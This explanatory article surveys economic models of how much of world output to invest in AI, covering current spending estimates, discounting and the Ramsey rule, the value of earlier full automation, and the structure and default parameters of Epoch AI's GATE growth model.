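# Economic models of how much of output to invest in AI

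## The question, the current level of spending and the economics needed

Every economy divides its annual output between consumption and investment, which includes houses, roads, machinery and research. Economists use models of AI investment to work out how much of that output should go to building artificial intelligence. This is a special case of a question that Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician, asked in 1928 about how much of its income a nation should save. Economists still answer it with a version of his method.

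The AI case draws attention because some models imply that investment should be far higher than it is. With its default settings, GATE, a growth model from the research group Epoch AI, implies that the best level of AI investment is tens of percent of world output, starting now. Actual spending is probably near 1 percent. Models with other assumptions give shares in between. Most of the disagreement comes from a few assumptions about technology, how people value the future and who collects the profits. Understanding them takes only a little economics.

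### What the AI investment share counts

The AI investment share is a year's spending on AI divided by that year's total output. The spending covers computing hardware, research into better hardware, and research into better software. Estimates of the share differ severalfold because people count different things as AI spending.

*Financing the AI Buildout*, a paper by Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) for the Brookings Institution, puts the cost of a typical 200-megawatt data center campus for training AI at about $8.2 billion. This consists of $5.6 billion for computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the building and $0.4 billion for extra power infrastructure. Equipment alone is therefore about two-thirds of the cost. The power figure covers items such as substations, transmission upgrades and grid connections. Including whole power stations would raise the total.

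Spending on chip factories is harder to count. A manufacturer recovers the cost of a factory through the price of its chips, so adding factory spending to chip purchases counts the same resources twice. But in a boom, manufacturers build factories well before they sell the chips, so counting only chip purchases leaves out that spending until years later.

Research spending also overlaps with hardware spending. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), describes three uses of data center capacity: research (many small experimental runs), training (fitting the final model) and inference (running the model for customers). The hardware figure therefore already includes the machines used for experiments, but not the researchers' salaries. Adding an AI developer's bill for rented computing to the cloud company's bill for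 the same machines would also be double counting. Counting only OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would leave out most AI computing, since Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that they used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's total in 2025.

The share of output spent on AI also depends on whose output is counted and how it is measured. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), which draws on International Monetary Fund forecasts, puts 2026 output at $32.64 trillion for the United States and $128 trillion for the world. The same spending is therefore about four times as large a share of US gross domestic product (GDP) as of gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. Those forecasts convert currencies at market exchange rates. Converting at purchasing power parity, which allows for lower prices in poorer countries, gives a world economy of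 around $180 trillion and reduces every world share by about 30 percent. GATE's simulations start in 2025 from a gross world product of $105 to 110 trillion, which is lower than either world figure.

### What the world spends now

Companies rarely report AI spending separately, so it has to be partly inferred. Epoch AI projects forward the 2015–2022 trend in US business spending on computers as a share of GDP and attributes everything above the trend to AI. It then adds data center construction and an estimate for networking equipment. *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026) uses this method to put AI-related spending at about 0.8 percent of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026. Spending on all computing infrastructure was about 1.5 percent of GDP (Epoch AI's overview page gives 1.4), compared with an average of 0.7 percent in 2015–2022. The AI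 estimate may be too high if some of the above-trend spending went to ordinary office computers, or too low if companies cut back on those to pay for AI.

A broader and more recent count, in Klein's (2026) *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, puts business spending on computers, telecommunications equipment and data center shells at 2.5 percent of US GDP in the third quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 1.3 percent in 2009–2024. Since the total includes laptops and phone networks, the excess over that average, 1.2 percent of GDP, is a better guide to AI spending. Klein's 2.5 percent and Juniewicz's 1.5 percent cover different equipment, so they can't be compared to get a growth rate.

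The closest available figure to a world total is the capital spending of the largest cloud companies. The analyst firm TrendForce tracks nine of them: Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports TrendForce's forecast that they will spend $957 billion in 2026, about double the 2025 amount, and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027. This is 0.75 percent of world output in 2026 and a little over 1 percent in 2027. The figure includes some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and excludes research salaries, smaller cloud companies, and whatever OpenAI and Anthropic build for themselves. These errors may roughly cancel. Even if the true figure for 2026 were twice as large, it would be 1.5 percent of world output.

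Forecasts in this field keep changing. In August TrendForce still expected $886.7 billion for 2026, with the five American companies accounting for nearly 90 percent of it, according to Evertiq's *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026* (2026).

The most prominent projection for the coming years is Van Nieuwerburgh's. Van Nieuwerburgh expects companies to complete 183 gigawatts of US data center capacity by 2032, which would cost about $7.5 trillion at roughly $41 billion per gigawatt. Early spending on projects that finish later brings the total to $10.3 trillion over 2025–2032, an average of 3.63 percent of US GDP a year. In the March 2026 draft, Van Nieuwerburgh projected $8.2 trillion and 2.8 percent by pricing 200 gigawatts at the same cost per gigawatt and spreading the sum over eight years in which GDP grows 5 percent a year. The projected total therefore rose by a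 quarter in under six months. It depends heavily on how many announced projects open. EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026) reports that in the September version Van Nieuwerburgh assumes 226.9 gigawatts never will.

According to the paper, US railroad investment averaged 2.24 percent of GDP from 1870 to 1890, and telecommunications and fiber investment averaged 1.10 percent from 1996 to 2003. The comparison is loose because, according to Van Nieuwerburgh, the historical figures were calculated on different bases, and the railroad figure, which omits locomotives and rolling stock, may be too low.

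The table gives these figures as shares of both US and world output. For the rows that cover only US spending, the last column is the share of US output multiplied by the US share of world output, which is a quarter.

| Measure | Period | Share of US GDP | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-related infrastructure in the US (Juniewicz) | Q1 2026 | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| All computing infrastructure in the US (Juniewicz) | Q1 2026 | 1.5% | 0.4% |
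| Computers, telecom equipment and data center shells in the US (Klein) | Q3 2026 | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| Projected US AI buildout (Van Nieuwerburgh) | 2025–2032 average | 3.63% | 0.9% |
| Capital spending of nine US and Chinese companies (Telecompaper) | 2026 | – | 0.75% |

These are shares of spending, not contributions to growth. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, ran the Federal Reserve's large model of the US economy with and without the data center boom and found that the buildout by itself had raised US GDP by only about 0.3 percent. Most of the equipment comes from abroad, and imports add nothing to domestic output. Where the chips come from doesn't matter for the question of how much to invest, because Americans have to pay for them either way. The world as a whole imports nothing, which is one reason to prefer measuring investment as a share of gross world product.

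Spending is also a poor measure of how much computing it buys. Carollo and colleagues note that prices of inputs such as memory chips have risen, which raises the share without adding any machines. But each generation of chips does more per dollar, so the quantity of computing can grow faster than the share.

### Weighing the present against the future

Working out how much an economy should invest in AI requires a standard for judging outcomes. Most of these models use a social planner, an imagined decision-maker who allocates all resources to maximize a representative household's lifetime welfare. For example, an economy might produce 100 units this year and ordinarily consume 80 and invest 20. If the planner invests 30 instead, consumption drops to 70 this year, and the extra 10 units of investment yield, say, 15 more units to consume next year. Whether that is a good trade depends on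 how the planner compares welfare in different years.

The answer depends partly on the time discount rate, β, which is the yearly rate at which future welfare counts for less simply because it is later. If β is 2 percent, welfare next year counts for about 0.98 as much as the same welfare now, and welfare in 35 years counts for about half as much. (Many papers use β for the factor 0.98 instead of the rate.) Discounting therefore matters a good deal over the decades that an AI buildout might take to pay off.

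The other part is the curvature of utility, η, which measures how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. In the usual formula, an extra dollar of consumption is worth c^(−η) to someone who already consumes c. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2.

The planner's problem includes both, with η set to 1 so that welfare is the logarithm of consumption. If the economy would otherwise consume 80 next year as well, giving up 10 units now lowers welfare by ln 80 − ln 70 = 0.134. The 15 units returned next year raise it by ln 95 − ln 80 = 0.172, or 0.168 after a year's discounting at 2 percent, so the planner invests. If next year's consumption was going to be 160 anyway, the same 15 units add only ln 175 − ln 160 = 0.090 before discounting. The planner then turns down a 50 percent return in one year, because the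 people who would receive it will already be twice as rich.

η also sets how much a person dislikes risk. An even chance of consuming 50 or 150 gives 100 on average, but it is worth only as much as consuming 87 for sure if η is 1, or 75 if η is 2. A person could easily dislike risk without being unwilling to postpone consumption, or the reverse, but for convenience the standard model uses η for both.

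The Ramsey rule condenses all this into a single line. Along the planner's best path, the interest rate r satisfies

r = β + η × g,

where g is the growth rate of consumption per person. The logic is that of the example. A unit saved today must earn enough to make up for impatience (β) and for the lower value of consumption to people who will be richer (η × g). With β at 2 percent, η at 1 and growth at 2 percent, investments have to return 4 percent a year to be worth making. At growth of 30 percent, the threshold Epoch AI uses for "explosive growth", they have to return 32 percent, and with η at 2 the figure is 62 percent. AI investment on a grand scale thus faces a hurdle that rises with its own success.

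### Capital, labor and machines that do the work

The return on investment depends on the production function, the formula that relates inputs to output. A common choice is Y = K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), where Y is output, K is capital (buildings, machines, computers) and L is labor. The exponents roughly match the shares of income that go to owners of capital and to workers.

With 1,000 units each of capital and labor, output is 1,000. If labor stays fixed, a second thousand units of capital raises output to 1,260, a third to 1,442 and a fourth to 1,587. Each addition raises output by less than the one before (260, then 182, then 145), only because the same number of workers has more equipment to look after. If labor had doubled along with capital, output would have doubled too.

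This limits how much saving can raise output. Suppose that capital wears out at 5 percent a year and that the economy invests 20 percent of its output. Capital grows until it reaches 8,000 units. Output is then 2,000 and investment is 400, all of which goes to replacing the capital that wore out that year, so growth stops. If the economy doubles its investment share to 40 percent, output rises to a new plateau about 41 percent higher and then stops growing again. In practice, better technology keeps economies growing past such plateaus, but extra investment alone cannot, because it can add machines but not workers.

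AI that could do a worker's job would change that. Suppose a machine does everything a worker does, wears out at the same 5 percent a year and costs 1 unit, which is what a worker produced in a year at the start. L then includes both people and machines, and an investor can buy more of it. Once the machines far outnumber the people, the economy produces the most with two-thirds of its capital in machine workers and one-third in other equipment. Each unit of capital then yields about 0.53 units of output a year, however much capital there is. Investing 20 percent of output adds 10.6 percent to the capital stock each year. Since 5 percent wears out, the economy grows at 5.6 percent a year without levelling off. At an investment share of 40 percent, it grows at 16 percent a year.

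Economists describe this as labor becoming accumulable. Doubling the investment share now nearly triples the growth rate permanently, whereas in the ordinary economy it produced a one-time gain of 41 percent. Most of the very large investment shares in the literature come from some version of this mechanism.

The price of the machines matters as much as their ability. If a machine worker costs 10 units instead of 1, each unit of capital yields only about 0.11 units of output. Investing 20 percent of output then adds capital equal to 2.3 percent of the stock each year, while 5 percent wears out, so the economy settles on a plateau as before. But Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms alone make AI models three times more efficient each year. Two years at that pace would bring a cost of 10 down to about 1.1, provided the machine could already do the job. This is why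 the models track effective compute, the amount of computation available after adjusting for better algorithms, and why they count software research as investment, just like chips.

The example also assumes that the machine can do every task. If people still have to do some tasks, the supply of labor for those tasks is again fixed, and diminishing returns come back. Their strength depends on how well the economy can get by with less of that work. Land, energy and minerals can have a similar effect.

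### Should, would and will

Discussions of AI spending run together three questions that have different answers.

GATE's headline share is how much of its output the world should invest in AI from a planner's point of view. The planner counts benefits to everyone and has no trouble raising the money.

In a textbook economy, every firm pays the full cost of what it does and collects the full benefit, so competitive firms that understood the technology as well as the planner does would spend as much as the planner would. Real firms do neither, so they can spend too little or too much. Suppose a research project costs 10 units and produces benefits worth 15, of which 7 go to competitors who copy the idea. The planner would fund the project, but the firm would not, because it would receive only 8. A firm might also spend 10 to earn 12, even though 9 of the 12 come from customers taken from a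 rival. The planner would not fund that project, because society gains only 3.

Forecasts of what the world will spend on AI depend on factors that a planner or an idealized firm can ignore, such as financing, grid connections, permits and chip deliveries. By Van Nieuwerburgh's figures, the five American companies on TrendForce's list made capital investments of over $400 billion in 2025, more than four times the roughly $97 billion of 2020. The paper projects more than $800 billion for 2026, which would exceed the companies' combined operating cash flow for the first time. The pace of building would then depend partly on what lenders and outside investors believe. The figure of 3.63 percent of US GDP belongs with these forecasts because it is what a particular construction schedule would cost, and it does not show whether that schedule is wise.

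Tens of percent of world output is therefore an answer to the first question, while the actual 0.75 percent is an answer to the third. The two may differ because the model is wrong about the technology, because firms capture too little of the gain to act on it, or because investors expect less from AI than the model assumes. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) examines the last possibility by working out what beliefs would justify current spending.

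## Why a large expected gain can justify spending a quarter of world output

The argument for investing tens of percent of world output in AI can be made without a full growth model. Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year. If AI will eventually do all of their work, reaching that point even a few months sooner could be worth trillions of dollars, so it could make sense to spend trillions to speed it up. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) gives this as a big part of why the best level of investment in GATE is so high.

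If anything, $50 trillion is low. The UN Statistics Division's *Reduced inequalities* puts labor's share of world GDP at 52.6 percent in 2025, and the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) puts world output that year at $118 trillion. These figures imply labor income of about $62 trillion. Labor income here means employees' pay plus the part of self-employed people's income that comes from their work, according to Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026).

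### What an earlier date is worth

Suppose full automation arrives in T years and then yields B dollars a year forever. At an interest rate of r, that benefit is worth (B/r) × e^(−rT) today. If B is $50 trillion, r is 5 percent and T is 10 years, the benefit is worth $1,000 trillion when it starts and about $607 trillion today.

Moving the date forward by one year adds one more year of benefits at the beginning and changes nothing after that. The gain is therefore a single year's benefit, discounted: B × e^(−rT), or about $30 trillion. By the IMF's figures, this is 26 percent of world output in 2025 and 24 percent of projected output in 2026. If automation is 20 years away, a year's advance is worth about $18 trillion, or 15 percent of 2026 output. Using an interest rate of 10 percent instead of moving the date has the same effect, because only the product of r and T matters. (A rate of 5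 percent suits an economy growing at an ordinary pace, and faster growth would call for a higher one.)

Now let the date depend on how much the world spends. If spending I brings automation at date T(I), the net gain is

W = (B/r) × e^(−rT(I)) − I.

One more dollar of spending costs a dollar and brings the date forward by −T′(I) years, each worth B × e^(−rT). Spending is at its best level when the two are equal:

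−T′(I) = 1 / (B × e^(−rT)).

If full automation is ten years away, bringing it forward by a year is worth $30 trillion, so another $1 trillion is worth spending if it gains at least 12 days. If automation is 20 years away, the same spending has to gain at least 20 days. Even if there were only a one-in-five chance that full automation was possible at all, a year's advance in the ten-year case would be worth $6 trillion on average, about 5 percent of world output.

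The $30 trillion is a one-time payment to bring automation forward by one year. Spending $30 trillion every year has to bring a much larger benefit to be worthwhile. Ten years of this spending breaks even if it brings automation in year 10 instead of year 20, because each $30 trillion payment then yields a benefit of $50 trillion ten years later. All the spending comes before any of the benefit. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* describes the same pattern in the full model, where investment rises well before AI produces much.

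Sevilla and colleagues made a related calculation in 2024, in an appendix to Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*. They asked how much consumption people would give up each year to have full automation in 20 years instead of 30. In their example, consumption stays constant until automation and then becomes infinite. Welfare in a year with consumption c is −1/c, which corresponds to a curvature of utility (η) of 2. Each year counts for 0.98 as much as the one before. Since −1/c never rises above zero, infinite consumption has a finite value.

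Each year before automation thus reduces welfare by 1/c, and later years don't reduce it. If automation arrives in year 30, there are 31 such years, counting the current one, or the equivalent of 23.3 after discounting. If it arrives in year 20, there are 21, or 17.3 after discounting. People are indifferent between the two if their consumption during the shorter wait is 17.3/23.3 = 0.74 of their consumption during the longer one. They would therefore give up as much as 26 percent of their consumption every year to have automation ten years sooner. For the United States, Sevilla and colleagues estimate this at about $4.7 trillion a year, nearly a fifth of US GDP.

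The result doesn't depend much on infinite consumption, which looks like the most extreme of the assumptions the paper calls aggressive. If consumption rises only tenfold after automation, the same method gives 24 percent of world output instead of 26, and if consumption doubles, it gives 15 percent. Discounting at 5 percent a year instead of 2 lowers the 26 percent figure to 17 percent.

The more serious limitation is that 26 percent is the most people would pay for a ten-year advance. The calculation doesn't show that spending this much would produce one. If half as much were enough, the rest would be wasted, and if the full amount gained only two years, it would cost more than it was worth.

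### How much the last dollar speeds things up

The best level of spending depends on how much an additional dollar speeds up the arrival of advanced AI. If money had no effect on the arrival date, even a gain of $607 trillion would not justify spending anything. Two people who agree on the size of the gain can still disagree about the effect of an additional dollar by a factor of ten or more.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which both model how fast a lab should develop AI, assume an elasticity of 0.5 between research computing and the speed of research. Quadrupling the computing therefore only doubles the speed. Neither paper estimates this value, and both apply it to a late stage of development, starting from AI that can already automate coding.

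A made-up example shows how much the elasticity, ε, matters. Suppose full automation would take 20 years at $1 trillion of spending a year, roughly the current level, and 20 × s^(−ε) years at $s trillion a year. The planner pays $s trillion a year until automation and receives $50 trillion a year afterward, all discounted at 5 percent.

| Elasticity of speed to spending | Best spending per year | Years until full automation | Share of 2026 world output |
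|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $43 trillion | 3 | 34% |
| 0.25 | $12 trillion | 11 | 9% |
| 0.1 | $3.3 trillion | 18 | 3% |

The gain is $50 trillion a year in every row. The first row is hard to believe because world spending rises 43-fold and the work is finished in three years, which is little time to build the factories and power plants. An elasticity of 0.5 might hold when spending doubles or quadruples but be far too high for larger increases.

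The elasticity for dollars can also be much lower than the elasticity for computing. If quadrupling spending only doubles the computing it buys, an elasticity of 0.5 for computing becomes 0.25 for dollars, and the best share drops from 34 to 9 percent. Something like this happens when chips are scarce. The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI* reports that in the months up to April 2026 the price of renting Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, rose by about 30 percent, so the same dollar rented 23 percent less computing. The three big makers of memory chips had already sold most of their 2026 supply. Extra spending in such a market mostly raises the income of chipmakers and cloud companies. Society loses little from this transfer, but it doesn't bring automation closer.

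One company can still speed up its own work by outbidding others for chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the leading developers, including the AI labs inside Google and Meta, together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing. They could grow for a while by taking over the rest. Moving chips from less useful work to research would help, but it would not increase the world's total supply.

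High prices do increase supply over several years. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, plans to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, and customers are asking for more. But other things then run short. Liu (*AI infrastructure faces four hurdles*, 2026) reports from an industry forum that the obstacles now include power and grid connections, the speed of construction, immature technologies and funding.

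A shortage of funding is a reason to think that the return on the last dollar is high, while a shortage of chips or power is a reason to think it is low. If a project has access to chips, land and power but lacks money, another dollar buys more computing. Ma (2026), in *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch*, describes a growing worry that there may not be enough capital to finance everyone's plans. Both kinds of shortage seem to exist at once, in different places.

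More computing may also bring less progress than it used to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that ever-larger investments will be needed to keep AI improving at the same rate. It estimates that the computing for a leading training run costs about $500 million and expects the next generation to cost $1–10 billion. New ideas can also get harder to find. In the climate-economy model of *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026), this makes the best investment share decline over time when AI's only effect is to speed up innovation.

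The best evidence that computing has a large effect on when AI reaches a given capability comes from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They study the length of software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. In their model, halving the growth rate of computing halves the growth rate of this task length. If past growth in computing continues, the model predicts that AI will succeed half the time at month-long tasks in 2029. Under OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028, this happens in 2033. For an 80 percent success rate, the delay is seven years.

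If full automation slipped by four years in the same way, from year 10 to year 14, the loss in the simple model would be about $110 trillion. Preventing that loss would justify a great deal of spending. But Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute limits progress in algorithms, which is close to assuming their conclusion. Existing models in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families fit their theory fairly well over four orders of magnitude of training compute, with some leveling off at the top. Their delays also come from growth rates that differ for years, so they don't show what one extra trillion dollars would do this year.

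Epoch AI's own *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* calls GATE's figure of $25 trillion for a single year dubious, because the returns to greater scale are deeply uncertain and a thousandfold increase in computing would probably cost at least a thousand times as much.

### Whether wages measure the benefit

Potlogea and Ho write that AI would capture much of the $50 trillion in labor compensation, but income that AI captures isn't necessarily new income. The example economy from the previous section shows the difference. It has 1,000 units of capital, 1,000 workers and an output of 1,000, of which workers earn two-thirds, or 667.

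Suppose first that 1,000 machine workers replace all the people, who stop working. Output is still 1,000. The owners of the machines receive the 667 that used to be wages, and society gains only people's free time. An investor would count the whole 667 as a return, but a planner would not.

If the 1,000 machines work alongside the people instead, output rises to 1,587. The gain of 587 happens to be close to the old wage bill of 667, but people's wages fall to 529 because labor is less scarce. With ten machines for every person, output rises to 4,946 and people's wages fall to 300. The gain is then almost six times the old wage bill.

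So the wage bill can greatly overstate or understate B, though it is about right when there is slightly more than one machine worker per person. In all of these cases, the cost of building, powering and replacing the machines must be subtracted from the gain. Economic growth raises the gain. If the benefit grows by 2 percent a year, as wages might have done anyway, bringing it forward a year from year 10 is worth $37 trillion instead of $30 trillion.

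B would be much smaller if AI could do only part of the work. The economist Daron Acemoglu argues that AI will learn tasks with clear criteria for success but contribute little to harder ones, such as hiring or teaching, and that workers will move to those harder tasks. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, this view leads to an estimate that AI affects at most 5 percent of output. Even if all of that output, about $6 trillion a year, were pure gain, bringing it forward from year 10 to year 9 would be worth less than $4 trillion. To be worthwhile, spending another trillion dollars would have to bring automation forward by about three months instead of 12 days. However, partial automation would also come sooner than full automation, so its benefits would be discounted less.

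Transfers affect welfare even though they don't change total income. Owners of capital tend to be better off than workers, so with any positive η, moving a dollar from wages to profits lowers welfare. The shift has been small so far, with labor's share of world GDP falling from 53.0 percent in 2015 to 52.6 percent in 2025, according to the UN. Full automation could eliminate most of labor's remaining share, depending on who owns the machines.

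Wages also leave out unpaid work, such as caring for relatives, and much of the benefit of medical discoveries that people would value far above their price. Including these would raise B. Damage from AI would lower it, and Potlogea and Ho say their case for more investment has to be weighed against such harms.

*GATE*, Epoch AI's 2025 technical paper, measures benefit by consumption rather than by the wage bill, so income that merely moves from workers to owners adds nothing. Because the model has only one kind of household, it includes no loss from such a transfer when the owners are richer than the workers. It also leaves out leisure, and so excludes the value of the time people would no longer have to spend working.

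## How the GATE model turns spending into automated work

The calculations so far assumed a single elasticity for how strongly extra spending speeds up automation. GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, replaces that number with a chain of equations. Epoch AI released it in March 2025 as a technical paper and an interactive website where users can change the assumptions.

GATE has three modules. The first turns spending into computing power, and the second turns computing power into automated work. The third combines that work with human labor and capital to produce output, which pays for the next round of spending. Spending in the first module can go to computing hardware, research into better hardware, or research into better software.

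### Buying hardware

GATE measures computing in operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. The hardware stock, Q, is the number of operations that the world's AI hardware can perform in a year. It grows with purchases and shrinks as equipment wears out:

dQ/dt = H × I − 0.3 × Q.

Here I is the hardware bought in a year, valued at list price, and H is hardware efficiency, the number of operations per year that a dollar of hardware provides. Epoch AI derives H's starting value of 10^18 from Nvidia's H100 chip, which performs about 10^15 operations per second. *GATE* prices the chip at $30,000 in one place and $40,000 in another, but both prices give the same efficiency after rounding.

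If 30 percent of hardware is lost each year, half of what is bought today is gone in about two years. The rate comes from a study of the 18,688 graphics chips in Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Those chips lasted 2.8 years on average before failing, which strictly implies a loss of 36 percent a year. But their replacements lasted longer, so even 30 percent may be too high for newer equipment.

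Hardware also costs more than its list price when the world buys a lot of it at once. If x is the capacity added in a year as a share of the existing stock, the total cost is

(Q/H) × [(1 + a × x)^χ − 1] / (a × χ),

where Q/H is the value of the existing stock at current list prices. The exponent χ is 4 and the timescale a is 2 years. Without this adjustment cost, the bill would be just (Q/H) × x.

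| Capacity added in a year, as a share of the stock | Average cost, as a multiple of list price | Cost of the last unit, as a multiple of list price |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 30% (the stock stays level) | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| 50% | 3.8 | 8 |
| 100% | 10 | 27 |

Spending as much in a year as the whole stock is worth adds only 37 percent to it. The same spending on ordinary capital, such as buildings and machinery, adds 73 percent, because there the exponent is 2 and the timescale is one year. (Epoch AI's online documentation for the model describes about 70 percent of such spending as lost, but the formula gives 27 percent.)

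The timescale for computing hardware is based on data on 635 chip factories built between 1990 and 2020, which took 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from construction to production, depending on the region. Epoch AI had no direct estimate of the exponent, so it used its judgment and chose a steep one because the supply chain for AI chips is hard to expand.

Recent growth suggests that GATE's formula understates how much hardware a rapid increase in spending can buy. AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At that pace, the formula puts the average cost of new hardware at 15 times the list price or more, far more than buyers are paying. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since list prices already include some of the cost of scarcity in the form of chipmakers' profits, but the formula still seems to make rapid growth too expensive.

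The model also sets a physical limit on total computing, because chips turn electricity into heat. Usable capacity is Q / (1 + Q/C), where Q is capacity before the limit and the cap C is 2 × 10^38 operations a year. Epoch AI bases the cap on the best efficiency it expects from current chip technology and on 1 percent of the energy that the Earth radiates each year. Starting capacity is 10^28 operations a year, so the cap hardly matters until very late.

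### Paying for research

Research makes each dollar of hardware, or each operation, go further. Hardware efficiency H grows at a yearly rate of

θ × H^(−φ) × R^λ × Λ,

where R is the year's spending on hardware research. Software efficiency, S, follows the same equation with its own values. S is 1 at the start of 2025, and it is 2 when better algorithms get as much out of one operation as the algorithms of 2025 got out of two. Effective compute is usable hardware capacity multiplied by S.

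The exponent λ is 0.14 for both kinds of research. Doubling the research budget therefore speeds up progress by only 10 percent, and multiplying it by ten speeds it up by 38 percent. Epoch AI started from an estimate of 0.4 for the effect of extra researchers on Stockfish, a chess program with unusually good data. Epoch AI multiplied that estimate by 0.35 because part of any budget increase goes to higher prices.

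The exponent φ slows progress as efficiency rises, since the easier ideas tend to come first. The factor Λ also slows progress, falling from 1 to 0 as efficiency approaches a technical limit. Progress runs at half speed once efficiency has covered half the distance to the limit, measured in factors of ten. The constant θ makes the equations match the initial rates of progress, which are 27.5 percent a year for hardware, on a research budget of $100 billion, and 70 percent a year for software, on a budget of $5 billion.

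Spending is the only input to research, so the equations have no separate term for AI systems that improve their own software.

In the long run, the ratio of λ to φ matters most. If research spending grows by 10 percent a year and efficiency is far from its limit, efficiency eventually grows by λ/φ times 10 percent a year. The Epoch AI documentation gives a ratio of 5.2 for hardware and 1.25 for software. The same ratios are the targets in the technical paper, but it calculates φ by dividing 0.4 by them, although λ is 0.14, so its actual ratios are only 1.8 and 0.44. If the software research budget stays at $5 billion, algorithms become 100 times as efficient after about 12 years with the documentation's ratio and about 23 years with the paper's. The documentation lists the ratios as inputs, so the website probably uses the documentation's higher ratios.

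Better software improves all existing hardware immediately, but better chips help only once someone buys them. Suppose the hardware stock is 100 units and purchases of 30 units a year keep it level. If software efficiency doubles, effective compute doubles immediately. If hardware efficiency doubles instead and there are no adjustment costs, the same spending would buy 60 units a year, and the stock would reach 130 after one year.

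With adjustment costs, the spending buys only 43 units and the stock reaches 113, because the formula penalizes growth in capacity rather than in the number of chips. This is questionable, since making a better chip at the same price doesn't necessarily take another factory.

The technical limits are rough. The hardware limit is 10^23 operations a year per dollar, 100,000 times the starting value. To get this figure, Epoch AI calculated how many operations a dollar of electricity could power, assuming the most efficient chips it thinks possible and electricity at a tenth of today's price, then spread the total over ten years. But the efficiency figure is for 4-bit arithmetic, which uses very short numbers, while the H100's speed is for 16-bit arithmetic. The paper's own 16-bit efficiency figure would give a limit of about 10^22.

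GATE limits software to 10,000 times its 2025 level, about as much progress as Epoch AI estimates for the decade after 2014. Epoch AI also considered a comparison with the human brain, which would allow a trillionfold improvement.

### Training AI systems and running them

Each year the planner divides effective compute between training AI systems and running them. Developers can copy a trained system any number of times, so the compute needed for training doesn't depend on how much work the systems do. The compute needed to run them rises with the amount of work.

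GATE adds up all the world's AI training as if it were a single run that never ends. Each developer trains its own systems, but the simplification matters little. If five developers split the training equally, each run would be a fifth of the size, which is a small difference compared with the range of training sizes in the model.

Using more compute to run a system can partly make up for less training, for example by letting it reason through more steps or try many answers and pick the best. In GATE, 100 times as much running compute has the same effect as 10 times as much training compute. The model limits the increase in running compute to a factor of 100,000, so a training run can count for at most √100,000 ≈ 316 times its actual size. Tasks that need more than that can't be automated until someone trains a bigger system.

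Because of this tradeoff, difficult tasks take more compute to run at first. If a task needs ten times as much training as the current system has had, the system can still do it, but running it takes 100 times as much compute as it will once training catches up.

The compute used to run AI determines how many digital workers there are, each of which does as much of a task as one person. For the easiest tasks, a digital worker needs at least 10^15 operations a year, based on early software for recognizing printed characters. For the hardest, it needs 10^24, based on an estimate for the human brain with a margin added. Between those two points, the requirement grows exponentially with difficulty.

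An H100 performs about 3 × 10^22 operations a year, so a digital worker for the hardest task needs 32 of them, which cost about $1 million at starting prices. For a task in the middle of the range, a single H100 could do the work of 1,000 people. Epoch AI has evidence only for the two ends of the range, so the cost of automating ordinary work could be very different from this estimate.

### From computing power to automated tasks

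The automation function relates effective training compute, C, to f, the share of all tasks that AI can do. C includes the bonus of up to 316 for longer running. Full automation takes 10^36.5 operations. Below a threshold of about 10^30.6, f stays at 10 percent, and between the two,

f = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log₁₀ C − 30.6) / (36.5 − 30.6).

Every tenfold increase in C above the threshold therefore adds about 15 percentage points. GATE ranks tasks only by how much computing they need. It does not distinguish office work from physical work, for which AI would also need robots.

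The initial 10 percent mostly describes what computers could do before the current wave of AI. Epoch AI chose it partly to match the 0.1 percent of world output that went to computing by the 2000s. It also fits Acemoglu and Restrepo's finding of a net change of about 10 percent in the task content of production between 1987 and 2017. The threshold rests on weaker evidence, mainly forecasts that AI could do a substantial share of work after another decade of growth in computing.

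The table lists the main defaults from the documentation, along with conflicting values from the technical paper.

| Quantity | Default | Conflicting value |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware lost each year | 30% | – |
| Adjustment cost exponent and timescale | 4 and 2 years | – |
| Starting and maximum hardware efficiency, in operations per year per dollar | 10^18 and 10^23 | – |
| Maximum software efficiency (2025 = 1) | 10^4 | 10^5 |
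| Starting software research | $5 billion | $10 billion |
| λ for software research | 0.14 | 0.0625 |
| λ/φ for hardware and software research | 5.2 and 1.25 | 1.8 and 0.44 |
| Largest training run at the start, in operations | 5 × 10^25 | – |
| Training compute for full automation, in operations | 10^36.5 | – |
| Distance from the threshold to full automation, as a share of the distance from the starting run | 0.55 | 0.52 |

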